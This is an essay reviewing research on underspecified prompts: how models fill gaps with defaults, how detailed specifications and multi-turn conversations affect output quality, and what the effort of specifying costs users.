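Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that rerunning a prompt often fails to reveal that it is ambiguous. One task asks for a function that returns the maximum value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. The intended answer was the largest whole number, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote functions that returned the largest number of any kind. Because the model read the prompt the same way each time, its outputs gave no sign that another reading was possible.

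A task has undergone *semantic collapse* if all the programs a model writes for it give the same output for every test input. Collapse is benign when the interpretation they share is the one the user wanted, and detrimental when it isn't. Someone who sees only the programs can't tell whether the collapse is benign or detrimental.

Richter and Papadakis tested three models on MBPP, a set of 378 short Python tasks, using descriptions that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten of a model's attempts behaved alike on 50% to 73% of the tasks. With 25 attempts, the range was 24% to 62%. On 23% to 55% of the tasks, a model wrote the same wrong program every time, compared with 10% to 16% with the original descriptions.

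Some of these wrong programs were unavoidable, since no program can satisfy contradictory instructions and nobody can guess every missing requirement. The important result is the lack of warning. Disagreement rose to 2.8 times its original level on average for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is a useful signal when it appears. But agreement doesn't show that the request was clear.

The formula for finding faults also shows why ten attempts are too few. If a model follows a second reading 10% of the time, the chance that ten attempts all miss it is 0.9^10, or 35%. A reading that appears 1% of the time takes about 300 attempts to catch with 95% probability. Richter and Papadakis estimate that making that many attempts at each MBPP task with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost over $391, compared with $1.30 for a single attempt at each.

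They also simulated an assistant that asks a question only when its attempts disagree. On the ambiguous tasks, this approach raised GPT-4.1 mini's success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below the 75.8% it reached with the original descriptions. On 23% of these tasks, the assistant's attempts all agreed but were wrong, so it returned a wrong program without asking a question.

### Questions that rely on a picture

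People often leave out details that they expect a picture to supply. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) collected 653 questions with images from Korean online communities. In a typical one, a user shows a metal fitting on a ceiling and asks how to remove "this". The researchers wrote a second version of each question that described the object and the situation in words, and scored the answers against a checklist based on the community's reply.

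Six models scored 8 to 22 points higher with the explicit versions of the questions. GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, and that of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano rose from 21.2% to 43.0%. Stronger models seem better at using the picture to work out what the user meant. In a small test with 100 English questions, the gains were only 3 to 7 points.

Even with web search, GPT-5 scored 55.6% on the original questions, slightly less than it scored on the explicit questions without search. Choi and colleagues explain that a question like "How do I do this?" contains no useful search terms, so a model has to work out what the user means before it can look anything up.

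However, the comparison favors the explicit questions. Another model, GPT-5.1, wrote them after looking at the image, and it could search the web to check names such as the title of a video game. GPT-5.1 therefore did some of the recognition that the original question left to the model being tested. A user who doesn't know what the fitting is called could not have written the explicit version, so the gains show how much the missing information helped, not what a more careful user would have achieved.

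### When the default serves the user well

Most of these experiments delete a detail from a complete request. Somebody had thought that detail worth writing down, so it is more likely to matter than the things people ordinarily leave out. The experiments therefore show how models handle omissions that matter, but not how often such omissions occur in ordinary prompts.

Choi and colleagues' work hints that models in use before GPT-5 could already give acceptable answers to most of the ordinary questions users typed. To make their collection difficult, they discarded questions for which the answers of three older models matched the community's answer fairly closely, which removed 87.6% of the questions that had passed a first check for unsuitable content. The measure of similarity was rough, however, and some of the discarded questions may have been clear to begin with.

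Developers also write down many things that a model would have done anyway. Without instruction, models met 65.2% of the requirements that Yang and colleagues took from existing prompts. In the study of research agents, removing preferences significantly lowered scores in only four of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark, although fewer questions contained preferences, which made any effect harder to detect. Even removing the scope did not always lower the score. When the words about severity were removed from a question about how methotrexate treats moderate-to-severe eczema, DR Tulu still covered severe cases and kept its perfect score.

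Models can also recover a missing detail from elsewhere in the prompt. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) removed requirements from programming tasks, made the wording vaguer or added typing errors. These changes worsened results on HumanEval, whose tasks have very short descriptions, but had almost no net effect on LiveCodeBench, whose tasks include worked examples and explicit limits.

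One LiveCodeBench task asks for the smallest possible sum of several different positive numbers, no two of which add up to a given total. Without the words "different" and "positive", the sum would have no minimum. But the prompt still includes an example whose answer is 18, which rules out that reading. The net effect of removing such words is small even though many individual programs changed, because about as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

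People don't always ask for clarification either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which one person directs another in a building task. When an instruction could refer to more than one thing, the builders rarely asked which and usually acted on an assumption, and the confusion sometimes came up again later. Language models given the same conversations did sometimes ask. A model that guesses may therefore do no worse than a person would, at least when a mistake is easy to see and undo.

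Defaults are least reliable for details that depend on the user's own situation, like the tonsils or the warranty. A user's satisfaction is also weak evidence that a default was right. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study by Herdağdelen and colleagues in which expert data analysts worked with AI agents. The researchers gave each agent random preferences about the analysis, such as which outcome to measure, and the analysts went along with them in 86% of their choices. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, but analysts with a different agent would often have accepted a different default.

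## When does more detail bring the output closer to what the user meant?

Users can replace an unreliable default by writing more, but a much longer prompt can still leave out the details that matter. The editor could add fifty words about warm light and happy children and still get a tablecloth. The eight words "Show the bare table top and two legs" would rule out most of the pictures she can't use. In the experiments with DALL-E, extra words clearly helped only the people who were copying a picture.

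### Three levels of specification

In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) varied how much people had to specify and measured the amount of prompting separately. Their 72 participants had all taken a course in requirements engineering, the practice of working out and writing down what a program must do. Each participant used the free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, to produce a short Python program. Half worked on a program that suggests meeting start times based on the day's calendar, and the other half on one that checks whether limited resources can satisfy a set of requests. The researchers deliberately left some rules out of both task descriptions.

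Onagh and Nayebi randomly divided the participants into three groups of 24, balanced for Python skill and experience with language models. The first group used ChatGPT without filling in a template. The second first filled in a short template with headings for the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints, assumptions and acceptance criteria (short descriptions of a situation and the expected result). The third filled in a longer template that also had headings for invariants (conditions that must hold in every valid result), prohibited behaviour, edge cases and tie-breaking rules. The researchers then ran every program through 33 tests that the participants had not seen.

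| | No written specification | Light template | Explicit rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures out of 33 | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Reduction in failures | – | 8.7% | 47.2% |
| Failed tests of invariants | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Failed tests of constraints | 76% | 71% | 51% |
| Failed tests of unsupported assumptions | 58% | 50% | 24% |
| Failed tests of edge cases | 48% | 48% | 31% |
| Failed tests of tie-breaking | 8% | 0% | 0% |

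The light template made little difference, while explicit rules cut failures by nearly half. Even so, only one program in the third group passed every test.

Onagh and Nayebi do not print their hidden tests, but an invented example shows how a program can break an unstated rule. The description of the meeting task requires slots to respect "typical working hours" and avoid existing events. Suppose the working day runs from 09:00 to 17:00, the calendar has events from 09:00 to 10:00 and from 10:30 to 16:30, and the user needs a full hour. Both gaps last only half an hour, so the program should return an empty list. A program that checks only whether the meeting *starts* during working hours and avoids other events will suggest 16:30, and the meeting will run until 17:30.

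Someone filling in the light template might write "working hours are 09:00 to 17:00", which is correct but still allows this mistake. The invariant "every meeting ends by 17:00" rules it out. The other headings in the longer template prompt the user to answer further questions, such as whether a meeting may start when another ends, and which slot comes first when several are free.

### Was it the rules or the extra work?

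In the first part of the experiment, participants sent an average of 4.87 prompts containing about 600 words in total. Differences in the number, length and kind of prompts did not explain the effect.

The effect of the extra thinking is harder to separate from that of the rules. Participants in the third group included only 60% of the elements of their specifications in their prompts, so the model did not receive the rest. Those who reused more elements had fewer failures, but this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Working out the rules may also have helped people notice mistakes in the code. Onagh and Nayebi accept that they measured the effect of the whole activity, including planning and reflection, and not of the wording alone.

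The size of the effect is uncertain too. A simple comparison found a highly significant difference among the three groups. A more cautious analysis that adjusted for the task found a similar reduction for explicit rules, but the reduction was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205). The tests also suited the longer template, which had headings for four of the five kinds of failure they covered. A checklist that fits the task less well would probably help less.

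Onagh and Nayebi also tried to identify the most useful parts of a specification. Programs were more likely to pass a test when the specification included invariants, prohibitions or functional requirements (statements of what the program must do). But only the longer template had headings for these, so this result mostly reflects the difference between the groups. Programs were less likely to pass when the specification included acceptance criteria. The researchers attribute this to acceptance criteria appearing in harder specifications, but a simpler explanation is that only the light template had a heading for them.

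Participants also predicted what share of the tests their programs would pass. Without a written specification, they overestimated this share by about 23 percentage points, while those who wrote explicit rules underestimated it by about 22. Underestimating is probably safer, since it leads to unnecessary checking instead of misplaced trust. After the first part of the experiment, the light-template group came closest, overestimating by about 6 points.

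In the second part, the researchers added a requirement, such as a rule that Friday meetings must not start after 15:00. Only eight of the 72 programs then failed a test they had previously passed. Four came from the group with explicit rules and two from each of the other two groups, too few to tell whether explicit rules make programs safer to change.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model would probably fill more of these gaps correctly. But it would not fill all of them, as the child-welfare programs in Zhang and Coston's study showed.

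### Can people learn what to include?

Unlike the participants in that experiment, most users have not studied requirements. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training helps in a randomised trial with 30 novices. Half spent 40 minutes practising how to state requirements with a tutoring program, which compared what they wrote with a reference list and gave hints about anything missing or wrong. The program could also show them the consequences of a vague instruction. For "Use keys to move pieces", it could produce a version of Tetris in which the pieces could move upward.

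The other half watched a 20-minute video of standard prompting advice, such as giving the model a role and specifying a format, and then practised with ChatGPT. Before and after the training, everyone saw examples of a simple game and a specialised chatbot and wrote prompts to recreate them. The score combined the share of requirements that the prompt stated correctly with the share of desired features that appeared in GPT-4o's output.

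The group trained in requirements improved by 19.1 percentage points, from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the other group improved by 0.7 points. The paper's abstract rounds these gains to 20% and 1%. The first group also wrote longer prompts in the final test, averaging 796 characters compared with 458, so its gain came with both more words and more information.

Ma and colleagues ran participants' prompts through Prompt Maker, a popular tool that adds a role, a clearer structure and other standard elements. With the tool, the group that had received standard advice gained 7.3 points, still well below the 19.1 points that the other group gained without it. The tool added some common requirements, such as a message for a tied game, but in 51 opportunities it never added the instruction to cross out the winning squares, because it had no information showing that the user wanted this.

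Prompt Maker also introduced mistakes. When two participants used the word "interactive", the tool turned this into a request for a full web application. This was much harder to build than the simple game they wanted, and the results were poor.

Ma and colleagues found that omissions hurt the output more than inaccuracies did. They suggest that models can correct wrong details but struggle to supply missing ones. However, participants each made several omissions and usually no more than one inaccurate statement, so the study could hardly have detected the effect of inaccuracies.

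The researchers later ran the same prompts on o3-mini, a newer model that reasons before answering. The gains rose to 23 points for the group trained in requirements and 2 points for the other group. The better model followed stated requirements more closely, so stating them helped more. But these participants could see the finished game or chatbot, so they only had to describe it, not work out what they wanted. The tutor also relied on a list of correct requirements, which nobody has for a user's own project. Even after training, the average score was 41%.

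### Checklists for particular tasks

A checklist can remind users what to include in a prompt without a training course. General advice such as "give enough context" doesn't specify which context matters, so Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, generated separate guidelines for different kinds of task. Their guideline for short Python programs includes instructions to state whether the function may change its input, what should happen in cases that might cause an error, and whether the output must keep the original order, which someone removing duplicates from a list may not think to mention.

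In this method, one model stands in for the user. It receives an incomplete request, a draft guideline and the correct answer, and writes a fuller prompt. A second model sees only that prompt and tries to solve the task. An optimiser then revises the guideline based on the results, and the process repeats. In tests on mathematics, medicine and programming, prompts written with the final guidelines improved average performance by 15.5% to 81.7%.

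These figures probably overstate the benefit to real users, because the simulated user can work backwards from the correct answer. Richter and colleagues reject prompts that copy too much of it, but they acknowledge that a reworded answer can get through. A patient who reads "mention your allergies" can supply a fact that the model lacks, but the same checklist is less helpful to a patient who doesn't know which symptom matters. The results are good evidence that the missing information matters, but weaker evidence that a checklist will lead people to provide it.

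### When a longer prompt stops helping

Adding detail to a prompt eventually stops helping. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model tests a prompt on many questions, groups the errors and rewrites the prompt to prevent them. GPT-4.1 answered the questions, which covered mathematics, financial calculations and problems that require facts from several passages.

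For the first kind of question, the starting prompt had a few lines telling GPT-4.1 to use only the passages, reason step by step and check its answer. When GPT-5 rewrote the prompt, it grew to several hundred words and accuracy rose from 55.5% to 68.4%. Many of the new rules described the exact form of answer that the scoring accepted, which GPT-4.1 couldn't have inferred from the question. For example, if a passage mentioned "approximately 100", the model should answer "100".

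Prompts tended to keep growing through later revisions, but much of the added text did not help. On the passage questions and the financial calculations, most of the improvement came early, and scores then levelled off. On mathematics, scores went up and down, and some later prompts did worse than shorter earlier ones. The mathematics set used for comparing prompts had only 123 questions, so some of this movement was probably chance, and the extra text did not clearly do harm. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues suspect that the later additions were redundant or too closely tailored to the practice questions.

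Adding instructions can do harm when they compete. Yang and colleagues found that stating every requirement in one prompt did not consistently help, partly because requirements can conflict and partly because models have limited ability to follow many at once. If the editor asks for both a generous breakfast for four and an almost bare table, the model can't fully satisfy both requests. Describing either one in more detail won't resolve the conflict, but saying which matters more might.

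Models can also perform worse when inputs are very long. Chroma, a company that sells search software for AI applications, argues that a common test makes long inputs look easier than they are. Models do well on this test, in which they have to find one sentence in a long text. Their performance drops significantly on NoLiMa, a harder version in which the question and the sentence use different words. On AbsenceBench, where models have to notice that a passage is missing, results get worse as the text gets longer.

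Chroma has a commercial interest in this point because its software selects relevant passages so that users don't have to send everything. The tests also used much longer inputs than most people would type, so they matter more for pasted material. If the editor attaches the company's whole design manual, the rule she needs may be worded "keep the product unobstructed", with no mention of a tablecloth. Repeating the important rule in the prompt is an easy precaution.

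### Saying everything at once or turn by turn

Users can start with a short request and add details as the conversation goes on, which is often easier than putting everything in the first message. But models often do worse when the same information is spread over several messages.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) divided each of 600 complete instructions into small pieces. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. In the divided version, a simulated user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then supplies the other facts one message at a time, with the melting last in the list.

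With all the facts, Jay gains 12 snowballs an hour and needs 5 hours. Before the user mentions the melting, a model can already calculate a plausible answer of 3 hours, which it then has to correct. The first message contains no numbers, so any answer at that point relies on invented ones.

The researchers tested 15 models on programming, database queries, software commands, mathematics, captions for tables, and summaries. On average, performance was 39% lower when models received the details one at a time than when they received the original instruction all at once. To check whether splitting the instruction had lost information, the researchers also put all the pieces into a single message as a list. Models then kept 95.1% of their original performance, so most of the loss came from receiving the details one at a time.

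For GPT-4o, the average scores on four of the tasks show the difference:

| How the model received the details | Score |
|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 |

Repeating everything at the end helped, but the model still did much worse than when it had the full list from the start. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to propose complete solutions too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then hold on to their earlier attempts. The models also gave too little weight to details from the middle of the conversation.

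Results also became less consistent. With the same instruction, the best conversations scored about 50 points higher than the worst. The models' best results fell by only 16% compared with single messages, so they could often still do the task, but not reliably. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, dividing an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

Tasks that split naturally into parts are an exception. When the simulated user supplied a document for translation two sentences at a time, scores barely changed, because a new sentence rarely alters the translation of an earlier one.

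The simulated users followed a script, and Laban and colleagues think that real conversations would go worse because people change their minds or forget details. But a real user who sees "3 hours" can reply that this is wrong and explain why, whereas the simulated user just moved on to the next fact. The models also had no warning that more details would follow. The loss in everyday use could therefore be larger or smaller than the one measured.

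### Do newer models still get lost?

Newer models still have this problem, but it is less severe. According to The Decoder's February 2026 news report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss shrank from 39% to 33% when Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. Programming improved most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) used the same method. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for GPT-4o, with larger drops for DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. GPT-5.6 Luna's drop was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest drop, so the model that does best with a full prompt isn't necessarily the best one to work with step by step. More capable models have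 come out since.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies mislead it. They replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering a small part of the total loss. Removing the replies improved results a lot on software commands but worsened them on programming, presumably because the earlier drafts contained useful code. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change fixed 303 failures and turned 195 successes into failures, although some answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway.

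Searching for information reduces the loss in some cases but doesn't remove it. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) gave ten models questions that required several facts, along with passages from a search system. When the clues arrived one at a time, answer quality fell by an average of 11.7% if the system searched with all the clues so far, and by 16.3% if it searched with only the latest message. A message such as "that person also directed a film" makes a poor search query without the messages before it. The scoring was generous because it counted the best answer a model gave at any point in the conversation.

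The weakness seems avoidable. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that recovered 75% to 100% of the loss on simple mathematics problems, although the smallest model did worse on complete prompts afterwards. The method also worked on other kinds of task with little further training, which suggests that models can learn to wait generally to answer until they have the information they need.

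For now, Laban and colleagues recommend starting a new conversation when the current one goes wrong, and putting all the instructions in a single message. Users can ask the model to summarise what they have told it and paste the summary into the new conversation. They should probably check the summary first, since the model may include its own assumptions.

This advice also suits people who discover what they want along the way. Once the editor has seen from the early pictures that she needs a bare table top, two visible legs and a headline strip, putting all three into a new prompt may work better than sending a fourth correction. The multi-turn tests did not cover pictures or creative writing, so she would have to try both approaches to see which works better.

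## What does specifying cost the user?

By the time the editor starts a new prompt, she has looked at several pictures she can't use and written a correction for each one. Timing her, counting her prompts and giving her a questionnaire would each measure part of this burden, and the results could easily conflict.

### Time and number of attempts

Time is the simplest measure, but ten minutes of irritated rewording counts the same as ten minutes spent working out what the catalogue page needs. Timing only the work at the screen also leaves out any thinking the editor does elsewhere.

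Researchers can count attempts automatically, but the counts are hard to interpret because people rephrase requests for different reasons. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports that reformulated requests to a creative assistant were more common in a chat window (44.4%) than in a searchable gallery (33.1%). People using the gallery rephrased because the results were irrelevant, while those using the chat mostly wanted to change a design they had seen, as in "make it bluer".

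Conversations with more prompts tend to have worse outcomes. Participants in *MonitrLLM* (2026) reported failure in 30.0% of their conversations with follow-up prompts and 12.0% of those with a single prompt. Failed conversations averaged about six user messages and successful ones about three. But difficult tasks probably cause both extra prompts and failures.

People also have longer conversations when the result matters more. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to study 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. Conversations about high-stakes work, such as legal contracts, averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for private tasks with no lasting consequences. The high-stakes requests were only about a fifth more precise on the researchers' scale, so most of the extra effort went into the exchange that followed.

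Word counts have similar problems. In *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026), one participant wrote 1,353 words over twelve turns and another wrote 138 in a single prompt, yet both prompts scored below 50% for structural completeness. None of these counts shows when a user has stopped after one attempt and put up with a poor result.

### Ratings, questionnaires and interviews

Many studies measure users' workload with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX (Hart and Staveland, 1988). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. Physical demand matters little when the task is writing a prompt. *QuAD* (2026), which tests a system for producing prompts, collects all six ratings but relies mainly on mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration.

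Ordinary chatbot use seems to take some effort but cause little frustration. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), 240 people used a chatbot to create something or get advice. Their ratings averaged between 64 and 67 for effort and between 10 and 17 for frustration. Waiting 20 seconds for a reply instead of 2 made no significant difference to any rating, although about four in five people noticed the longer wait.

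NASA-TLX covers a whole task, so it can't separate the effort of writing a prompt from the effort of reading the answer. It also doesn't record whether the effort was useful. People usually fill it in after one short session, so it would miss irritation that builds up over months.

The User Burden Scale, the older questionnaire that *Alignment Debt* builds on, also covers privacy and money, but not prompting. Interviews can cover any topic and are the best way to learn why people gave up. However, they depend on memory, and researchers usually ask about conversations that went wrong, so interviews can't show how common such conversations are.

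### What developers and students report

For *What Needs Attention?* (2025), Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues surveyed 238 developers at GitHub and Microsoft in February and March 2024 about their trust in generative AI. One of the strongest influences on trust was whether a tool kept to the developer's goals, and developers rated the tools relatively poorly on this.

Their written comments help explain why. Developers said they had to phrase requests laboriously and often "over-specify" details, particularly when a task had technical constraints. If the prompt failed, they changed it by trial and error. Some never got what they had asked for, and one wrote, "Sometimes I have to settle for something not quite what I want."

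Settling saves the user time and attempts but, as Castro and colleagues' model predicts, it lowers the output's fidelity to what the user wanted.

Besides prompting, the developers described having to check code that looked right but was subtly wrong, and rewrite code to fit their projects. One developer said this rewriting made a task take longer than it would have without AI. A study that measured only prompting would leave out the time spent checking and rewriting.

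Choudhuri and colleagues group the comments by theme but do not report how many developers raised each one. The researchers also asked specifically about challenges and risks, which invites complaints. The tools are now almost three years old. But a third of the respondents had more than 15 years of experience in software, so lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to explain their trouble.

*Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks* does report how often students described particular difficulties, but the figures come from only about 30 people. The survey ran from July to September 2026 and covered 234 students, of whom 12.8% answered the optional question about difficulties. About 12 of those who answered (40%) had trouble getting the output to match their intent. About seven found it hard to formulate a prompt at all.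 These two groups may overlap, because one comment could count under both headings.

Twelve students are about 5% of the sample. The true share could be much higher, because people often skip optional questions. In the comments, one student felt that the model still didn't understand after they had described things in great detail. Another wrote that after repeated requests for revisions, the model "becomes confused" and its output gets worse.

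The students were nevertheless confident in their prompting, and 72.2% agreed that they could refine a prompt after seeing the first answer. According to the study, someone can be willing to revise a prompt without knowing what is wrong with it. A self-rating of this kind can't distinguish that willingness from knowing what to fix.

### Do some users pay more than others?

*Alignment Debt* surveyed 411 AI users, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria, about the challenges they faced. It sorted answers from 385 of them into four types of burden, and one person could have several.

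| Type of burden | What respondents could report | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | AI misunderstands their accent or language, lacks cultural awareness, is biased or seems rude | 51.9% |
| Infrastructural | AI needs a stronger internet signal or takes too long to answer | 43.1% |
| Epistemic | AI gives wrong answers, spreads misinformation or doesn't show its sources | 33.8% |
| Interaction | They struggle with prompting or being understood | 14.0% |

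Prompting comes last, but the comparison isn't quite fair because respondents had four ways to report a cultural or linguistic burden and only one to report an interaction burden. The other types of burden can also make specifying harder. For example, 29.0% said AI misunderstood their accent or language, and these users may have to rephrase a request or avoid their dialect. If mobile data is expensive and the connection is slow, each further attempt also costs money.

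People who had trouble with prompting (an interaction burden) checked answers against other sources about as often as everyone else, so checking doesn't seem to be how they cope. Among people with an epistemic burden, 91.5% checked, compared with 80.8% of those without one. This difference makes sense, because looking up a fact can expose a wrong answer but can't help users explain what they meant.

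The finding that all 385 people had at least one burden is less striking than it sounds, because the question asked which challenges they had and the scoring left out anyone who chose only privacy or "other". The survey didn't measure how much time or effort each burden took, and it included nobody outside Kenya and Nigeria, so it can't show that people there spend more of either than people elsewhere. It may well understate the burden in both countries, because it recruited online and reached mostly young, well-educated people who used AI every day.

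### Does prompting exclude people who write poorly?

Nielsen (2023) argues in *The Articulation Barrier* that requiring users to write prompts in prose excludes much of the population. He states that half the people in rich countries can't write well enough to use ChatGPT properly. He expects that fewer than 20% can make advanced use of such systems, and his best estimate is 10%.

Nielsen relies on an OECD study of adult reading, with data from 2012 to 2017. Readers in its lower range can't work out meaning across longer stretches of text. Nielsen found no comparable study of writing and assumed that writing is harder than reading. That assumption is reasonable, but his figures of 10% and 20% are guesses, as he makes clear. The reading data also can't show how well someone has to write for a model to interpret their request correctly.

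Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested part of this question in *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-5.5 rewrite medical exam questions in several styles, including the simple and slightly vague language of someone with low literacy. For the expert style, they kept the original question and added instructions to reason systematically. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, answered every version and got 82.4% right in the low-literacy style and 83.4% in the expert style.

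This was the only statistically significant difference between any two styles, and it was barely significant. For this model, plain or clumsy wording seems to do very little harm when the prompt includes the facts. But the rewriting kept every symptom and all the possible answers, whereas a real patient who struggles to write may leave out the symptom that matters. The test did not measure whether weak writers omit more of the information the model needs.

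Evidence suggests that experience matters too. *Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (2024) cites research in which people who were younger, better educated or more fluent in English tended to be more skilled with AI. It argues that less skilled users may give up too early, because their first results mislead them about what the system can do.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, found some support for this in interviews with 16 chatbot users. Five of them, including schoolteachers and retired people, had little experience with complex tasks. All five tended to abandon a conversation that went wrong because they didn't realise they could tell the chatbot what to change.

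The other 11 worked in technology companies and universities and used chatbots regularly. Several of them also had trouble finding words. One said, "I know what I want, but I don't have the right adjectives". It is therefore not only people with weak literacy who struggle to put what they want into words. Nielsen himself notes that department heads rarely get the software they want from a written specification.

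### How revising leads to frustration

Revising a prompt is more annoying because changes don't reliably bring the result closer to what the user wants. The editor can't tell from a new picture which of her words made the difference. Some developers in Choudhuri and colleagues' survey also complained that they got no indication of which part of a prompt had affected the output, and that the same request could produce different results on different days.

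Most of the experienced users Sharma and colleagues interviewed started with what took the least effort, repeating or rephrasing the request. Some then divided the task into steps or added detail. If that failed, they started a new conversation, tried another model, or took an imperfect answer and fixed it by hand. One stopped giving feedback if the model got basic things wrong more than twice. Another gave up on a task if it wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes.

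Sharma and colleagues describe how users and models make each other worse. The model drifts from the goal, or apologises and gives the same answer again. The user sees that the last correction didn't work and puts less effort into the next one, perhaps writing only "Improve the flow", which gives the model even less information about what to change. One participant admitted to yelling at the model three or four times before starting a new chat.

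Giving up after a few attempts can be sensible. Suppose an attempt takes the editor 3 minutes and getting the picture another way would take 20. Another attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above 3/20, or 15%. If she begins with no idea of that chance and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then her estimate after *n* failures is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

Her estimate is 1/2 at the start, 1/6 after four failures and 1/7, or about 14%, after five. She should stop then, after 15 minutes. The calculation assumes that she learns only that each attempt failed. If she could see why a picture had gone wrong, her next attempt would be more likely to work and she would have a reason to continue.

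Shao and colleagues' classifier found "friction", meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. In 42.0% of these, an underspecified request and a misreading by the model made each other worse. In another 18.8%, the friction came from the user's underspecified request. In nearly all the rest, it came from the model, for example when the model lacked an ability or invented a fact.

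Users reached a productive outcome in 61.8% of cases when they corrected the misunderstanding or supplied missing material, in 67.1% when they asked clarifying questions, and in 81.5%, the highest rate, when they challenged the model's reasoning. Rewording the same request worked less well and made no progress in 19.8% of cases. This may be partly because new wording often adds no information. But people may also reword a prompt because they can't see what went wrong, and those cases would be harder to fix by any method.

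These figures depend on how a model classified each conversation, and the researchers checked only ten examples per category by hand. Friction is also much broader than frustration, since it includes helpful exchanges that clarify a request. The data miss people who leave and start again in a new chat.

Some dissatisfaction comes from factual errors, which a better prompt won't do much to fix. *WildFeedback* (2024) classified complaints in ChatGPT conversations and found that factual errors were a frequent cause, while insufficient detail accounted for 5.5% of complaints and ignored requests for 3.9%.

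Repeated correction seems to wear users down. *RecalibrateGPT* (2026) collected 96 examples of corrections that 12 heavy users had to retype, and the users described fatigue mainly from conversations that broke down over several turns. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) found that messages such as "thats still wrong" in students' ChatGPT logs were among the strongest signs that a student would stop engaging. This doesn't prove that frustration made them stop, since being unable to solve a problem could make a student both annoyed and likely to quit. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), an earlier version of the same study, treats such breakdowns as inevitable and argues that what matters is repairing them before the student gives up.

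### What users gain from the effort

Writing more can also make people feel that the result is theirs. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) had people write short stories themselves or prompt an AI to write them. Longer prompts gave participants a stronger sense of owning the story. Their comments suggest that they also thought more about the prompt and often added plot details.

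That study mostly forced people to write a set number of words. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel instead tried making short prompts inconvenient. In one version, participants had to hold down the submit button for up to a minute. In another, they had to move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The more they wrote, the less they had to do, and they could submit a 150-word prompt immediately.

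Twenty-nine people tried both versions and an ordinary button. In a second experiment, 30 others did the same but also saw AI suggestions phrased as questions about the story, such as how two characters became friends. The table gives the medians, with all ratings out of 100.

| | Ordinary button | Hold the button | Move the slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the prompt | 15 | 35 | 49 |
| Sense of ownership | 28.3 | 41 | 47.5 |
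| Effort | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Frustration | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Words, with AI suggestions | 19 | 155 | 150.5 |
| Ownership, with AI suggestions | 39.5 | 59.1 | 49.4 |
| Effort, with AI suggestions | 9.5 | 50 | 45 |

The inconvenience made people write more and feel more ownership, but it also made them work harder and get more frustrated. The effort score with the ordinary button was 4, far below the 64 to 67 that chatbot users reported in the study of waiting times. The tasks differed, but a gap this large suggests that effort scores are useful mainly for comparisons within one study.

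The AI suggestions added about 100 words to the prompts in the two inconvenient versions, but ownership was not significantly higher than in the first experiment. Joshi and Vogel suspect that thought and effort matter more than length. In the first experiment, ownership correlated at 0.50 with mental demand and only 0.28 with word count. However, median ownership for holding the button was 18 points higher with suggestions than without, and with about 30 people in each experiment, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

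A sense of ownership is different from fidelity. One participant felt closer to the story after moving the slider because "I sort of had to work for it", although moving a slider adds nothing to the plot. People may value something more because they worked for it. Everyone also used the ordinary button first, so practice may explain some of the longer prompts.

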